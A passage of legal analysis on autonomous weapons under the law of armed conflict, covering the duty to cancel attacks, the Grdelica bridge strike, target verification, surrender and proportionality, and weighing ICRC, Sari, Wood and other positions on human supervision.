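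Information may also reach only the weapon. A munition's software might detect a navigation fault and break off the attack, which would have the effect that the rule seeks. Schmitt and Thurnher see a weapon's programmed thresholds in this way, as criteria for shutting down. The ICRC accepts that such features matter when choosing between weapons, but denies that they are enough to satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. Such features can stop an attack only for reasons that somebody programmed, so an attacker may still need a person to deal with other reasons to stop.

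The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is limited by what is feasible. Article 57(2)(b) does not use that word, though the neighbouring duties to verify targets and to choose suitable weapons do, but the difference is small in practice. The ICRC describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend, and the British declaration has much the same effect. A supervisor who sees a bus half a second before impact and can do nothing has not broken the law, but cancelling is clearly feasible for one who has a minute and an abort button.

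### The train on the Grdelica bridge

A 1999 strike illustrates how this works when time is very short. On 12 April, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an allied aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia with two guided bombs. Both hit a passenger train, and at least ten people died. The *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), written by a committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, discusses the case.

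The report quotes General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander at the time, who said the controller of the first bomb was many miles away, watching the aim point on a screen. Clark said the train came into view less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. An outside analyst, Ekkehard Wenz, argued that the cockpit video NATO had released ran faster than real time, so the controller had had longer to react. The committee replied that even on Wenz's estimate the controller probably had less than seven or eight seconds.

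The committee considered the bridge a legitimate military objective and found that the controller had not targeted the train deliberately. The controller had very little time and failed to recognise that the train was arriving. The committee saw no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. After that bomb hit, the controller saw that the bridge was still standing, chose a new aim point at the other end and released another bomb. By then the train had slid forward, and the second bomb hit it as well. The members disagreed about whether releasing the second bomb was reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate the incident.

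The first bomb supports those who stress planning. A person was watching the target live and had some ability to steer the weapon, but this made no difference. Checking the railway timetable, or having an observer with a wider view of the line, might have done more to protect the passengers than any amount of attention to the screen.

By the time the second bomb was released, however, the controller knew that there was a train on the bridge and had an opportunity to reconsider. An autonomous weapon with a stored instruction to strike both ends of the bridge would have struck again without giving anyone that opportunity. The case therefore supports a pause for human judgement between strikes more clearly than it supports watching a single weapon in its last seconds.

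The committee's advice against opening a criminal investigation is a limited precedent. Such an investigation requires more than a breach of Article 57, so the advice does not settle whether the crew took every feasible precaution.

### Whether attackers must keep the ability to cancel

The text of Article 57(2)(b) does not require an attacker to keep the means of cancelling an attack. If the duty to cancel binds only those who can cancel, an attacker might therefore escape it by using a weapon that nobody can stop. Reading the duty to include keeping the means of cancelling would prevent this, but the use of artillery is strong evidence against that reading. Nobody can recall a shell in flight, yet armies fired shells long before states agreed the Protocol in 1977 and have done so ever since, and those states did not understand themselves to be outlawing artillery.

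The comparison with shells has limits, however. A shell typically takes about a minute to reach a place that somebody has chosen. The munition in the radar hunt may circle for an hour and then strike anywhere within 100 square kilometres. Far more can change in that time, and Roorda says the possibility of change between decision and effect is one of five things the decision-maker must consider. The law allows a short loss of control over a chosen target, but this is weak evidence that it allows a long one over a target the weapon will select.

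The ICRC relies on the duty to choose means and methods of attack that avoid or minimise civilian harm, so it does not need to claim that attackers must be able to recall every weapon. Its rule that an attacker cannot blame an autonomous weapon for a missing precaution also applies when the weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the attacker may have to choose it. This answers the objection about shells, because the same duty applies to artillery. A commander who can choose between a shell and a bomb that a pilot can steer away must take that difference into account. If only shells are available, the commander may fire them, provided the attack is otherwise lawful.

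Schmitt and Thurnher hold a similar view, although they reach the opposite conclusion about banning autonomous weapons. They write that the law would forbid using an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one could be expected to cause less civilian harm, would be no less likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. They add that an autonomous weapon might have better sensors than the available crewed alternative, in which case the rule could favour using it and a ban would leave civilians less safe.

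The remaining dispute is over how much military disadvantage makes an alternative infeasible. Suppose a commander has two munitions for the radar hunt, identical except that one has a video link and an abort command. If both are ready and the link works, it is hard to see a lawful reason for choosing the one without it. If the link adds a 20% chance that the enemy will locate the launch crew, Schmitt and Thurnher could treat this as a good reason not to use it. The ICRC, which also counts military considerations, could not dismiss the risk either, but it would ask whether a smaller search area or a different method of attack could remove it. If the armed forces never bought the version with a link, the commander has no choice to make, and the rule about choosing between available weapons has little effect.

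To close this last gap, the ICRC says that developers need to design autonomous weapons so that the user can monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Weapons without these features must instead have an effective mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. So even the ICRC does not insist that every autonomous weapon have a supervisor who can stop it. It also wants a new treaty to require effective supervision and timely intervention, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what the existing rules require.

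Existing law therefore seems to require attackers to keep the ability to cancel an attack when a feasible choice of weapon or method would give them that ability and having it would probably spare civilians. A self-destruct timer would be a poor substitute because it only limits how long the danger lasts and cannot call off the attack if a bus carrying civilians approaches.

### When an attack begins and ends

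The duty to cancel applies to an "attack", so when it starts to apply depends on whether an attack begins at activation or only when the weapon detects or selects a target. Suppose that in the radar hunt, the commander activates the munition at 10:00 and families stop beside a silent radar at 10:30. The radar starts transmitting at 10:40, and the munition hits it a minute later. The start of the attack determines whether the duty already applies when the families arrive.

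If the attack began at activation, it is already under way when the families stop at 10:30. A supervisor who sees them has ten minutes before the munition detects the radar, and Article 57(2)(b) requires the supervisor to cancel or suspend the attack if the expected harm has become excessive. If the attack begins only at detection, Article 57(2)(b) would not apply until 10:40, and the supervisor would have one minute to act under it. The general duty of constant care would still apply before then, because it covers all military operations, but it is much less specific about what the supervisor must do.

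The ICRC gives two reasons for preferring activation. First, people have to make the legal assessments, and they can do so only before activation, because the weapon then selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Second, a landmine treaty, Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, already works this way. Under it, several rules that normally govern attacks apply as soon as soldiers lay a mine, however long it is before anybody steps on it.

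If the attack began later than activation, the duties of "those who plan or decide upon an attack" would apply at a moment when no person need be planning or deciding anything. Either someone would have to make a decision at 10:40, and the law would then require human approval of every strike, or there would be no one to perform those duties. Dating the attack from activation avoids this problem because a person certainly decides to activate the weapon.

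If the attack starts with the commander's decision at 10:00, it lasts much longer, and Article 57(2)(b) applies for the whole of the munition's flight. The early start should suit those who think planning is enough, because it places the commander's legal assessment within the attack. But they cannot then treat the hour that follows as outside the attack.

The end of an attack has received less attention. The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, and considers all of them to begin at activation. The munition in the radar hunt has four warheads, so at 10:00 the commander may be starting up to four attacks. Each attack would then seem to end with its own strike, or when the munition runs out of time or somebody deactivates it. After the first strike, the other three attacks would still be in progress and could be cancelled.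 Treating the whole flight as one attack has the same practical result, because a supervisor could suspend what remained of it.

### Whether the ICRC's two demands fit together

The ICRC wants commanders to satisfy themselves, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it could carry out will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers it. It also wants supervisors who can intervene afterwards. The second demand seems unnecessary if the first is met, because a supervisor would need to stop a strike only if the commander's assessment was wrong.

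The two are compatible if the advance assessment is understood as a forecast. It covers only reasonably foreseeable changes, and the ICRC elsewhere refers to a user who is "reasonably satisfied" about the weapon's effects. A commander can meet that standard and still be wrong. Supervision then deals with changes the forecast missed, and with foreseeable changes that were too unlikely to rule out the attack but happened anyway.

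The ICRC dates an attack from activation because, in its view, people can assess a strike only before that point. If this were literally true, a supervisor could not judge anything afterwards, and the ICRC's demand for continued monitoring would make no sense. By definition, an autonomous weapon needs no further human intervention after activation, but this does not prevent a person from watching and forming a new judgement. It would be more accurate to say that activation is the last point at which an assessment is certain to take place.

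A further question is whether a commander may count on the supervisor when making the forecast. In the invented figures for the radar hunt, a supervisor cut the chance of an unhandled deviation from 26% to 6%. Boulanin and colleagues would let supervision partly compensate for a difficult environment, whereas the ICRC wants strict limits first and supervision as well. The ICRC's order seems safer, because a commander who activates a weapon in a doubtful place on the grounds that somebody will be watching makes the lawfulness of the attack depend on that person's attention and a radio link. But ignoring the supervisor entirely would be odd, since the law treats every other reliable precaution as relevant to the harm an attacker should expect.

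### What human control is for

The dispute so far has been about what the existing rules require, but Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the purposes of human control. They write for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. They want a new treaty or protocol to require human control, and they derive the content of that control from three roles that a person should play.

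The human supervisor's first role is to act as a fail-safe. A person should be able to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing them excessive harm. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that systems built with machine learning can make strange mistakes that a human operator would easily notice. The second role is to secure accountability. If a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person did it, the commander, the programmers and the manufacturer may each be able to say that they neither intended it nor could have predicted it, and then nobody is criminally liable. The third role is to act as a moral agent, so that decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property remain with someone who can understand what is at stake.

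Of these, the fail-safe role is the most direct reason to keep a person involved after activation, because a malfunction in flight cannot be detected before launch. The accountability argument is less decisive. Roorda's commander is an identifiable person who made the central decision, and adding a supervisor could even make responsibility less clear if the two blame each other. Supervision helps more clearly if it creates a record of who knew what and when. On moral agency, supporters of the wider loop can reply that a moral agent made the decision at launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini would then have to show that a decision about a class of targets is too remote from the individuals whom the weapon eventually strikes.

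They would require different levels of human control for different weapons and uses. By default, a person would select each target, possibly from a list that a program suggests, but states could agree on exceptions. For deliberate targeting, a program could propose the strike, and a person would only have to approve it after confirming that nothing relevant had changed since the planning stage. For systems that protect occupied sites or vehicles from incoming missiles, a human veto might be enough. They regard a weapon that strikes without any human involvement after activation as incompatible with meaningful control.

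They object that the wider loop separates a state's duty from its power to act. The state owes care to civilians in the area for as long as the attack lasts, but once the weapon is active, none of the state's agents can influence what happens. This is a persuasive reason to prefer weapons that somebody can stop. It fails as a statement of existing law, because it would also rule out shells, which can be used lawfully even though nobody can stop them once fired.

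### The freedom not to use lawful force

All of these arguments treat the supervisor as a safeguard against unlawful strikes. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that human choice would matter even if the weapon never made an unlawful strike. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, but they still object to a weapon that engages a target with no person in or on the loop.

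Shany and Shereshevsky argue from the structure of the laws of war, which permit attacks on legitimate targets but never oblige anybody to carry them out. They recall a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because the man now looked to him like a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist".

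An autonomous weapon whose target profile matched the man would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that, over a whole war, such weapons could lead militaries to use all the force the law permits, all the time and against every legitimate target, instead of using it selectively. They also see a loss of dignity on both sides, because the attacker can no longer change their mind at the last moment and the person under attack can no longer hope for that.

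Soldiers' feelings can also make them cruel. A frightened or vengeful soldier may shoot someone whom a machine would have spared, and anyone arguing from compassion has to count those cases too. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by arguing that the choice itself has value, whatever the motive. But if sparing someone on a whim has value simply because a person chose it, it becomes less clear why that value should outweigh the lives that a more accurate weapon might save. They concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, this could override their argument, which in their view only raises the standard that such benefits must meet.

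Another objection is that planners can build restraint into the weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher expect armed forces to set thresholds much stricter than the law requires, partly because nobody will be in the loop. A commander can also leave lawful targets out of the profile or load only four warheads, so an autonomous attack need not use all the force that the law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a weapon programmed to refrain from some lawful attacks would weaken their argument from the law's permissive structure, though they see few signs that states plan to build one. The objection does not fully account for the Orwell story, because a strict threshold spares only categories of people that somebody thought of beforehand, and nobody would have written a rule for a soldier holding up his trousers as he ran.

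The argument also depends heavily on the target. It is strongest when a weapon selects people. It still applies somewhat when a weapon hunts radar vehicles, since a crew may be inside, but a supervisor who sees only a radio signal on a map has little opportunity to show mercy. It barely applies when a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile, because the missile carries no people.

Shany and Shereshevsky admit that, without a specific agreement to outlaw autonomous weapons, it is difficult to argue that existing law prohibits them. They look for support in the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague conferences around 1900 and applies the laws of humanity and the dictates of public conscience to cases that treaties do not cover. They warn that new duties derived from such general principles may fail if important states reject them, as largely happened when the ICRC argued from the principle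 of humanity that attackers must use the least harmful means even against legitimate targets. They find more support in human rights law. In 2019 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, commenting on the right to life, wrote that autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raise difficult legal and ethical questions, but it did not go as far as saying that a person must be able to stop them.

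## Distinction when a target's status changes during the attack

The law protects people and objects according to what they are, or what they are doing, at the time of the attack. A target that was lawful when the commander activated the weapon can therefore be protected by the time the weapon strikes.

Soldiers who surrender, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, become *hors de combat* (out of the fight) and are protected by Article 41 of Additional Protocol I. A civilian who stops taking part in the fighting regains protection, and a truck that the enemy requisitioned to take soldiers to the front stops being a military objective when that use ends. An object can also be a military objective because of its purpose, meaning how the enemy plans to use it. A bridge that enemy troops are about to cross can qualify this way, but it may lose that status if they choose another route.

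These changes may not alter what a sensor measures. The surrendering soldier still wears the same uniform, and the truck and the bridge keep their shape.

### Targets that are military by nature

Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars contribute to the enemy's military action because of what they are, so their status is much less likely to change. The ICRC concludes that users must limit autonomous weapons to targets whose legal classification will probably stay the same between activation and strike. It considers this difficult, if not impossible, to ensure for objects that are military targets only because of their location, purpose or use, and wants a treaty to limit the weapons to objects that are military by nature.

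Even a tank can stop being a military objective, because destroying it must still offer a definite military advantage at the time. Destroying a tank that its crew has wrecked and abandoned may offer none. Article 41 protects crew members who are climbing out with their hands up, whatever the tank's status.

The weapon may also mistake something else for a tank. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that strikes heavy construction vehicles because they match its target profile. He argues that this would not make the weapon itself unlawful. Even using it near such vehicles could be lawful, for example if the enemy armour was critical, the weapon was the most discriminating one available, and the risk to civilians did not outweigh the advantage. The ICRC is stricter and calls an attack indiscriminate if the attacker activates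 a weapon against a type of troop carrier where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

Wood weighs risk against advantage in a way that resembles the proportionality rule, but that rule concerns incidental harm from an attack on a military objective. When a bulldozer triggers the strike, the target is not a military objective, so it is odd to call the driver's death incidental. Wood could reply that the whole deployment is one attack, directed at the armour. That is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's view that a separate attack occurs each time the weapon selects and engages a target.

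### Raised hands

Suppose an armed drone searches a trench line for people in enemy uniform while a supervisor watches its video. A soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands. Unless the designers added a check for surrender, the drone's software still classifies him as a person in enemy uniform, and the drone strikes.

The ICRC doubts that such a check would be reliable. In sensor data, the movements of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands may resemble those of one preparing to shoulder it. States also have no single agreed signal of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate.

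Wood replies that the law requires less than critics suppose. Article 41 protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the attacker does not have to guess at hidden intentions. The recognised signals usually involve acts that end the threat, such as laying down arms. Wood says that machines can reliably recognise these signals and that some weapons already do so.

Besides recognising a pose, the software would have to follow the soldier's behaviour over time, because the protection lasts only while the soldier commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It would also need a microphone to register a shouted surrender.

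A supervisor would usually recognize raised hands as surrender at once and could save the soldier's life by stopping the strike. This works only if the supervisor is looking at that soldier, and not at another part of the trench, while there is still time to abort.

### A wounded fighter

Article 41 protects wounded fighters only if their wounds leave them incapable of defending themselves. As Wood points out, a badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. The drone's sensors might detect a warm human shape lying on the ground, which could be a wounded soldier or a healthy one taking aim. Designers could program the software to spare anyone lying down, but enemy soldiers would soon learn to do so to avoid attack. The ICRC adds that some wounded soldiers gesture incoherently in pain, while others move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get medical care, which could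 look like an advance.

A human supervisor may be little better than the weapon at recognizing that a soldier is out of the fight. Video from above might show that he has lost his weapon or that comrades are dragging him away, but it might show only a body in a ditch. Wood compares infantry clearing a trench, who may hear a man screaming, with a helicopter crew, who cannot. Article 41 protects those who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. Attackers are judged on the information reasonably available to them, so the law requires less of the helicopter crew than of the infantry.

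A supervisor with a good camera has more information than a drone acting alone, so the attacker should recognise and spare more wounded soldiers. An attacker might therefore seem better off legally without the camera, but the duty to take feasible precautions limits that advantage because it may require the attacker to choose the version of the weapon that has one.

### A civilian truck of the targeted shape

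Suppose a weapon is searching for a type of truck that the enemy uses to carry troops. When the weapon is activated, soldiers are riding in one of these trucks. Half an hour later, they return it to its owner, who uses it to drive his family away from the fighting. The sensor detects the same shape and a warm engine throughout.

A supervisor might see children and bedding in an open truck, but would learn little from the outside of a closed one. Continuous observation since the soldiers got out, or a report of the handover from another source, would help more.

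The supervisor may therefore still be unsure about the truck, in which case the Protocol's presumption of civilian status applies, as it does to people. Under on-the-loop supervision, however, the strike goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes, so an unsure supervisor must abort it rather than wait for proof that the truck is civilian. Referral fits the presumption better, but only if the weapon can detect that the target's status is in doubt.

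Even a clear view of a civilian may not show whether he is taking part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and attackers may target him while he does so, but if he wants them for himself, he remains protected. Both thefts look the same on video, so the supervisor would need intelligence about the man, and pausing the attack would help only if it gave somebody time to find that intelligence.

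### A decoy or spoofed signal

A decoy can draw a strike onto a protected object even if the object's status has not changed, because the enemy has made it produce the reading that triggers an attack. For example, if the enemy puts an imitation radar transmitter on a block of flats, a radar-hunting munition will detect the signal it is designed to attack, and nothing in that signal will make it hold fire.

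A supervisor who sees only the munition's own data, perhaps as a symbol on a map, has no reason to intervene either. One with a separate camera would see the flats and could abort. A supervisor's value against decoys therefore depends largely on having information that the enemy has not also faked. An inflatable tank might fool both the software and a person watching the video. Striking it in an empty field would only waste a warhead, but striking it beside a house could kill people.

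### Who must verify a target, and to what standard

Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it must take every feasible step to check that its targets are lawful. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) divides this duty into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, assess how reliable it is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the person or object about to be struck is the one that was assessed. Sari calls the last task *individuation*.

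He argues that checking a class of targets in advance is not enough to fulfil the duty. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives by nature, but that does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or a lorry. The Protocol refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and courts have likewise looked at particular targets. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, UN appeal judges refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful.

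When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that these duties could realistically apply only to senior commanders. Sari finds that most states now take a wider view. Under the British military manual, responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and depends on whether a person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. By that test, a supervisor with authority to abort strikes would seem to share the duty to verify.

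The duty concerns effort, so an attacker who did everything feasible has complied even if the target turns out to be civilian. States disagree about how sure the attacker must be:

| Source | Standard, as Sari reports it |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary of 1987 | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not |
| United Kingdom | Benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial |
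| United States | Honest, good-faith belief, not mere speculation |

Sari thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger of getting the target wrong, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold.

Somebody must decide before activation what confidence level an autonomous weapon needs to attack. This is difficult because a level that is acceptable for a radar in open farmland may be too low once families have stopped beside it. Confidence also measures only how well a sensor reading matches the target profile, so software can identify a type of truck with 99% confidence without any information about who is using it.

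Verification must continue until the strike. The British manual, for example, describes an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation there moves elsewhere. The Norwegian manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again, even if the person is on an approved target list.

### How people and machines divide the work

One of the two weapons Sari compares is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that flies to an area chosen before launch and searches for hostile radars, much like the munition in the radar hunt. People decide in advance that such radars are lawful targets, compile a library of their signals and set the required level of confidence. The munition then gathers signals, checks them against the library and selects a matching transmitter. Sari considers the machine's role modest, because the signal it detects also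 defines the class of targets. The decoy on the flats exposes a weakness in this reasoning, because it emits a matching signal but is not a radar. According to the manufacturer, the Harpy abandons its attack if the signal stops, so a radar crew could save themselves by switching the radar off.

The other weapon is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. In normal use, an operator assigns each bomb its own target. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for several types of target, ranks what it finds and tracks its choice until impact. It would recognise objects by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability would depend on how closely the two correspond. They might correspond well for a self-propelled gun, but a truck's shape does not show how it is being used at a given moment.

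Sari argues that Article 57 does not reserve any of the four tasks for humans. A machine that holds fire when its confidence is too low applies the presumption of civilian status just as a person would. Jensen (2020) also argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the rules require an analysis, which machines may one day carry out at least as well as people.

Sari says that, other things being equal, the duty requires human involvement where people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine. He makes an exception where the delay would cause a military disadvantage that manifestly outweighs the protection gained.

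### Sari's disagreement with the ICRC

Sari objects to the ICRC's view that people must complete the legal assessments before activation, because nobody can finish verifying a target when no specific target exists yet. He also argues that if machines may never do any of the legal work, nobody could use an autonomous weapon lawfully. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion, so Sari thinks it must accept that machines may sometimes do some of the legal work.

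The ICRC's partial answer is to allow machines to carry out technical tasks, provided that people judge whether those processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. The commander in the radar hunt can therefore verify the general claim that anything in this box that transmits this signal during the next hour will be a military objective. If that is true, comparing signals involves little more legal judgement than the working of a fuse. Sari replies that the technical and legal parts cannot be separated so neatly, because matching a reading to a profile is itself part of verification. His reply is more convincing for learned visual features than for radar signals.

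In practice, both positions would allow a well-planned hunt for radars but make a hunt for trucks very hard to justify. Sari would accept a truck hunt if the machine could verify targets well enough, or if it returned control to a person along with the information needed to decide. The ICRC would prohibit the truck hunt by treaty.

Sari's account also gives the supervisor a larger legal role. If verification is unfinished after activation, a supervisor who checks a truck is helping to perform the original duty to verify the target, as well as being ready to cancel the attack if something goes wrong. Armed forces would then have to plan for that check and give the supervisor the information needed to make it.

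### The proposed ban on autonomous attacks on people

People are the hardest targets for either approach. A person's status can change within seconds, and the signals that reveal it depend on context. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations. It therefore wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), repeats the call for a ban on weapons designed to target people and argues that the people least able to develop such weapons, or to defend themselves against them, will suffer most from their use.

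The ICRC also points to the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An attacker who used a swarm of drones that could not recognise surrender or incapacity might break that rule, because the swarm could be expected to strike already defenceless soldiers. The ICRC cites the ban on anti-personnel mines, which does not cover anti-vehicle mines, as a precedent for treating people differently from objects. It expects a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to work best if it is adopted before the weapons are developed.

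The speed at which a target's status can change is not enough to justify a ban on autonomous weapons. A soldier can also surrender while a missile that someone aimed at him is in the air, and the law does not prohibit such missiles. But with the missile, someone looked at the soldier before firing. With an autonomous weapon, the supervisor may be the first person to look at him, and has to find him on the screen, understand what he is doing and stop the strike in the seconds that remain.

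Armed forces can reliably ensure that a human checks each person before a strike only by requiring approval for every strike, but they would then no longer be using the weapon autonomously. This supports the ban better than speed does.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that a machine might do the check itself. Software that recognised raised hands could hold fire faster than any supervisor could react. Wood thinks machines can also identify uniforms at least as well as a soldier in a similar situation, which would make their use against people easiest to defend in wars between uniformed armies. Sari's analysis would allow even complete delegation if the system could verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

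A commander may be able to limit an autonomous weapon to a stretch of front with no civilians, but soldiers there still surrender and get wounded, and their uniforms do not change when they do. Good sensors might identify most clear surrenders. They are much less likely to identify a man who has stopped fighting because he is losing consciousness, especially in smoke or darkness. In wars where fighters wear civilian clothes, checking for uniforms does not help either.

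The case for the ban is therefore strong for present technology, although the ban would put more people at risk if machines later became better than frightened soldiers at sparing them. It would also leave some people unprotected, because it covers only weapons that target people directly. An autonomous weapon could still attack a tank while its crew were climbing out to surrender. Unless its software checked for surrender, the crew would depend on a supervisor to notice them.

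## Proportionality when harm or military advantage changes during the attack

A target can remain a military objective while the proportionality of striking it changes. Expected civilian harm usually changes because of events near the target, which a camera might show, but the anticipated military advantage often changes because of events many kilometres away, at a headquarters or elsewhere in the battle.

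### The two forecasts

Zając (2023), in *AWS Compliance with the Ethical Principle of Proportionality*, divides the assessment into three tasks that different people can perform: estimating the civilian harm, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm would be excessive. Zając writes about ethics but works from the legal wording of the rule.

The ICRC counts indirect as well as direct harm, however late or distant, if the attacker could reasonably foresee it. Zając gives the example of a strike on a bridge that damages the power plant next to it, so that people die days later because they cannot phone for an ambulance.

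The advantage must be "concrete and direct", which the ICRC takes to mean substantial and relatively close. Protecting aircraft that will fly past the radar this morning is such an advantage, but the hope that losing the radar will discourage the enemy's government is not.

A proportionality assessment relies on forecasts of both harm and military advantage, because a commander has to decide before anyone can know the result. Van den Boogaard describes proportionality as the commander's last check before an operation, but the duty to cancel or suspend an attack means it still has to be assessed after the operation begins. When new information arrives, a new forecast is needed, based on what people know at that moment.

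### No exchange rate between lives and advantage

The law sets no fixed ratio between civilian harm and military advantage, and could hardly set one, since the two have no common unit. Zając, following the ICRC's 1987 commentary, measures advantage in ground gained and enemy forces weakened, but the value of either depends on the commander's plan. A tank matters far more if it blocks the road the commander has chosen for a major offensive.

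Comparing lives with lives is only a little easier. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Zając quotes, suggests that a country should weigh its own soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equally. This is a moral proposal, not a legal rule, and commanders seldom know how many soldiers a strike will save. J.D. Wright proposes grading both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial and comparing the grades. Zając objects that commanders would then have to argue about the meaning of "moderate" instead of "excessive".

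Zając thinks reasonable people would agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy one tank is nearly always excessive, and that killing one usually is not. Many cases between those numbers are unclear. Several legal scholars read the word "excessive" as forbidding only a clear imbalance, which would let an attacker go ahead in a close case. Adil Haque argues that ethics requires attackers to hold fire unless the harm is clearly proportionate. A supervisor needs to know before the attack starts which approach to follow, because there may be no time to decide when a doubtful case arises.

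### Three changes in the radar hunt

Suppose the radars in the box guide missile batteries along the route of an air raid planned for 11:00. When the commander activates the munition at 10:00, the staff judge that a strike on one of the radars might kill two farm workers. The commander accepts this risk because the batteries could shoot down several aircraft. By 10:30, one of three things has happened.

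| Change | Effect on the assessment | What the munition could detect | Who could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus carrying 20 people stops near the radar | Expected harm rises | The bus, if the munition has a camera and suitable software | A supervisor with live video |
| Headquarters calls off the air raid | Advantage falls | Nothing | Headquarters |
| An earlier strike has disabled the battery, but its radar still transmits | Advantage falls | Nothing, because the signal is the same | Whoever assessed the earlier strike |

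Even a camera might show a bus without showing whether it is empty.

Whether the bus makes the strike unlawful depends on how far away it has stopped, how powerful the warhead is and what the radar threatens. But the ICRC, in a 2018 report on an expert meeting about proportionality, holds that even harm that is not excessive is lawful only if the attacker has also taken all feasible precautions. So an attacker who could feasibly wait ten minutes for the bus to leave would have to wait, even if the radar were important enough to outweigh the danger to the passengers.

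When headquarters calls off the raid, destroying the radar still has some military value because the enemy can use it tomorrow, but there are no longer any aircraft to protect this morning. The deaths of two farm workers, which the commander accepted at 10:00, may now be excessive. If nobody is near the radar, the cancellation does not affect proportionality because there is no civilian harm to weigh.

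The disabled battery also raises a question of distinction. If the radar has no launchers left to guide, destroying it may offer no definite military advantage, and it would then no longer be a military objective. Some advantage probably remains, however, because the enemy might repair the battery or connect the radar to other launchers. The attacker must then weigh the farm workers' lives against that smaller advantage.

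### Several strikes under one activation

The munition carries four warheads, so the commander also has to know whether to count the advantage of the four strikes together. Ten states, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have emphasised that attackers should assess advantage from the attack as a whole, and the US military's law of war manual gives similar guidance. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form one concerted attack, but insists that the attack be a finite event with defined limits. Without such limits, a commander could count winning the war as the advantage of every strike.

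Strikes cannot be assessed together just because they result from the same activation. The ICRC considers how they relate to one another, for example whether the attacker intends them to destroy a single composite objective, such as an air-defence system. If four radars guard the route of the raid, the commander may count each strike's contribution to opening that route. If the munition finds a radar that covers a different valley, the commander must weigh that strike separately, even though the same munition carries it out.

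How much each strike contributes to the raid also changes during the attack. Suppose the aircraft can get through once any three of the four radars are out of action. After three successful strikes, the fourth adds almost nothing. If all four must be out of action, the last strike is worth more than it was at activation, because it now lets the aircraft through. If all four must be out of action but one turns out to be beyond the munition's reach, further strikes no longer help the raid. The munition receives the same signal in all three cases.

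An attacker who assesses the military advantage of a raid as a whole should assess the civilian harm as a whole too, as van den Boogaard does with his swarm of drones in a city. If the staff expect two civilian deaths at each of the four radars, they should weigh eight deaths against the advantage of the whole raid. Weighing two deaths at a time would count the same advantage four times. Assessing the advantage as a whole also makes it easier to lose, because cancelling the raid removes it from every remaining strike at once.

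### Van den Boogaard's case for a human commander

Van den Boogaard expects complex algorithms to reliably identify the military advantage of attacking a particular target, and he sees no apparent legal obstacle to autonomous weapons in places without civilians, such as deep under the high seas. But he has doubts about attacks that may harm civilians, because the proportionality rule has many qualitative and subjective elements and depends heavily on time and context. He argues that a weapon lacks the human ability to take the whole situation into account in a complex and quickly changing place.

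He would also prevent weapons from making decisions above the tactical level without a human commander's input, because the advantage of a larger operation depends partly on strategy and politics. A 2015 article by van den Boogaard likewise concludes that weapons cannot assess proportionality above that level on their own. In his view, people must remain in the loop, at least for the time being.

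The argument about context is qualified with "for the time being" because it may weaken as software improves. The argument about command should last longer, because better image recognition would not enable a munition to detect that two governments had just agreed to a ceasefire. That argument requires a commander to feed higher-level decisions into the attack, but not necessarily a person to approve every strike. Van den Boogaard also thinks the constant flow of data he calls for could reduce civilian harm.

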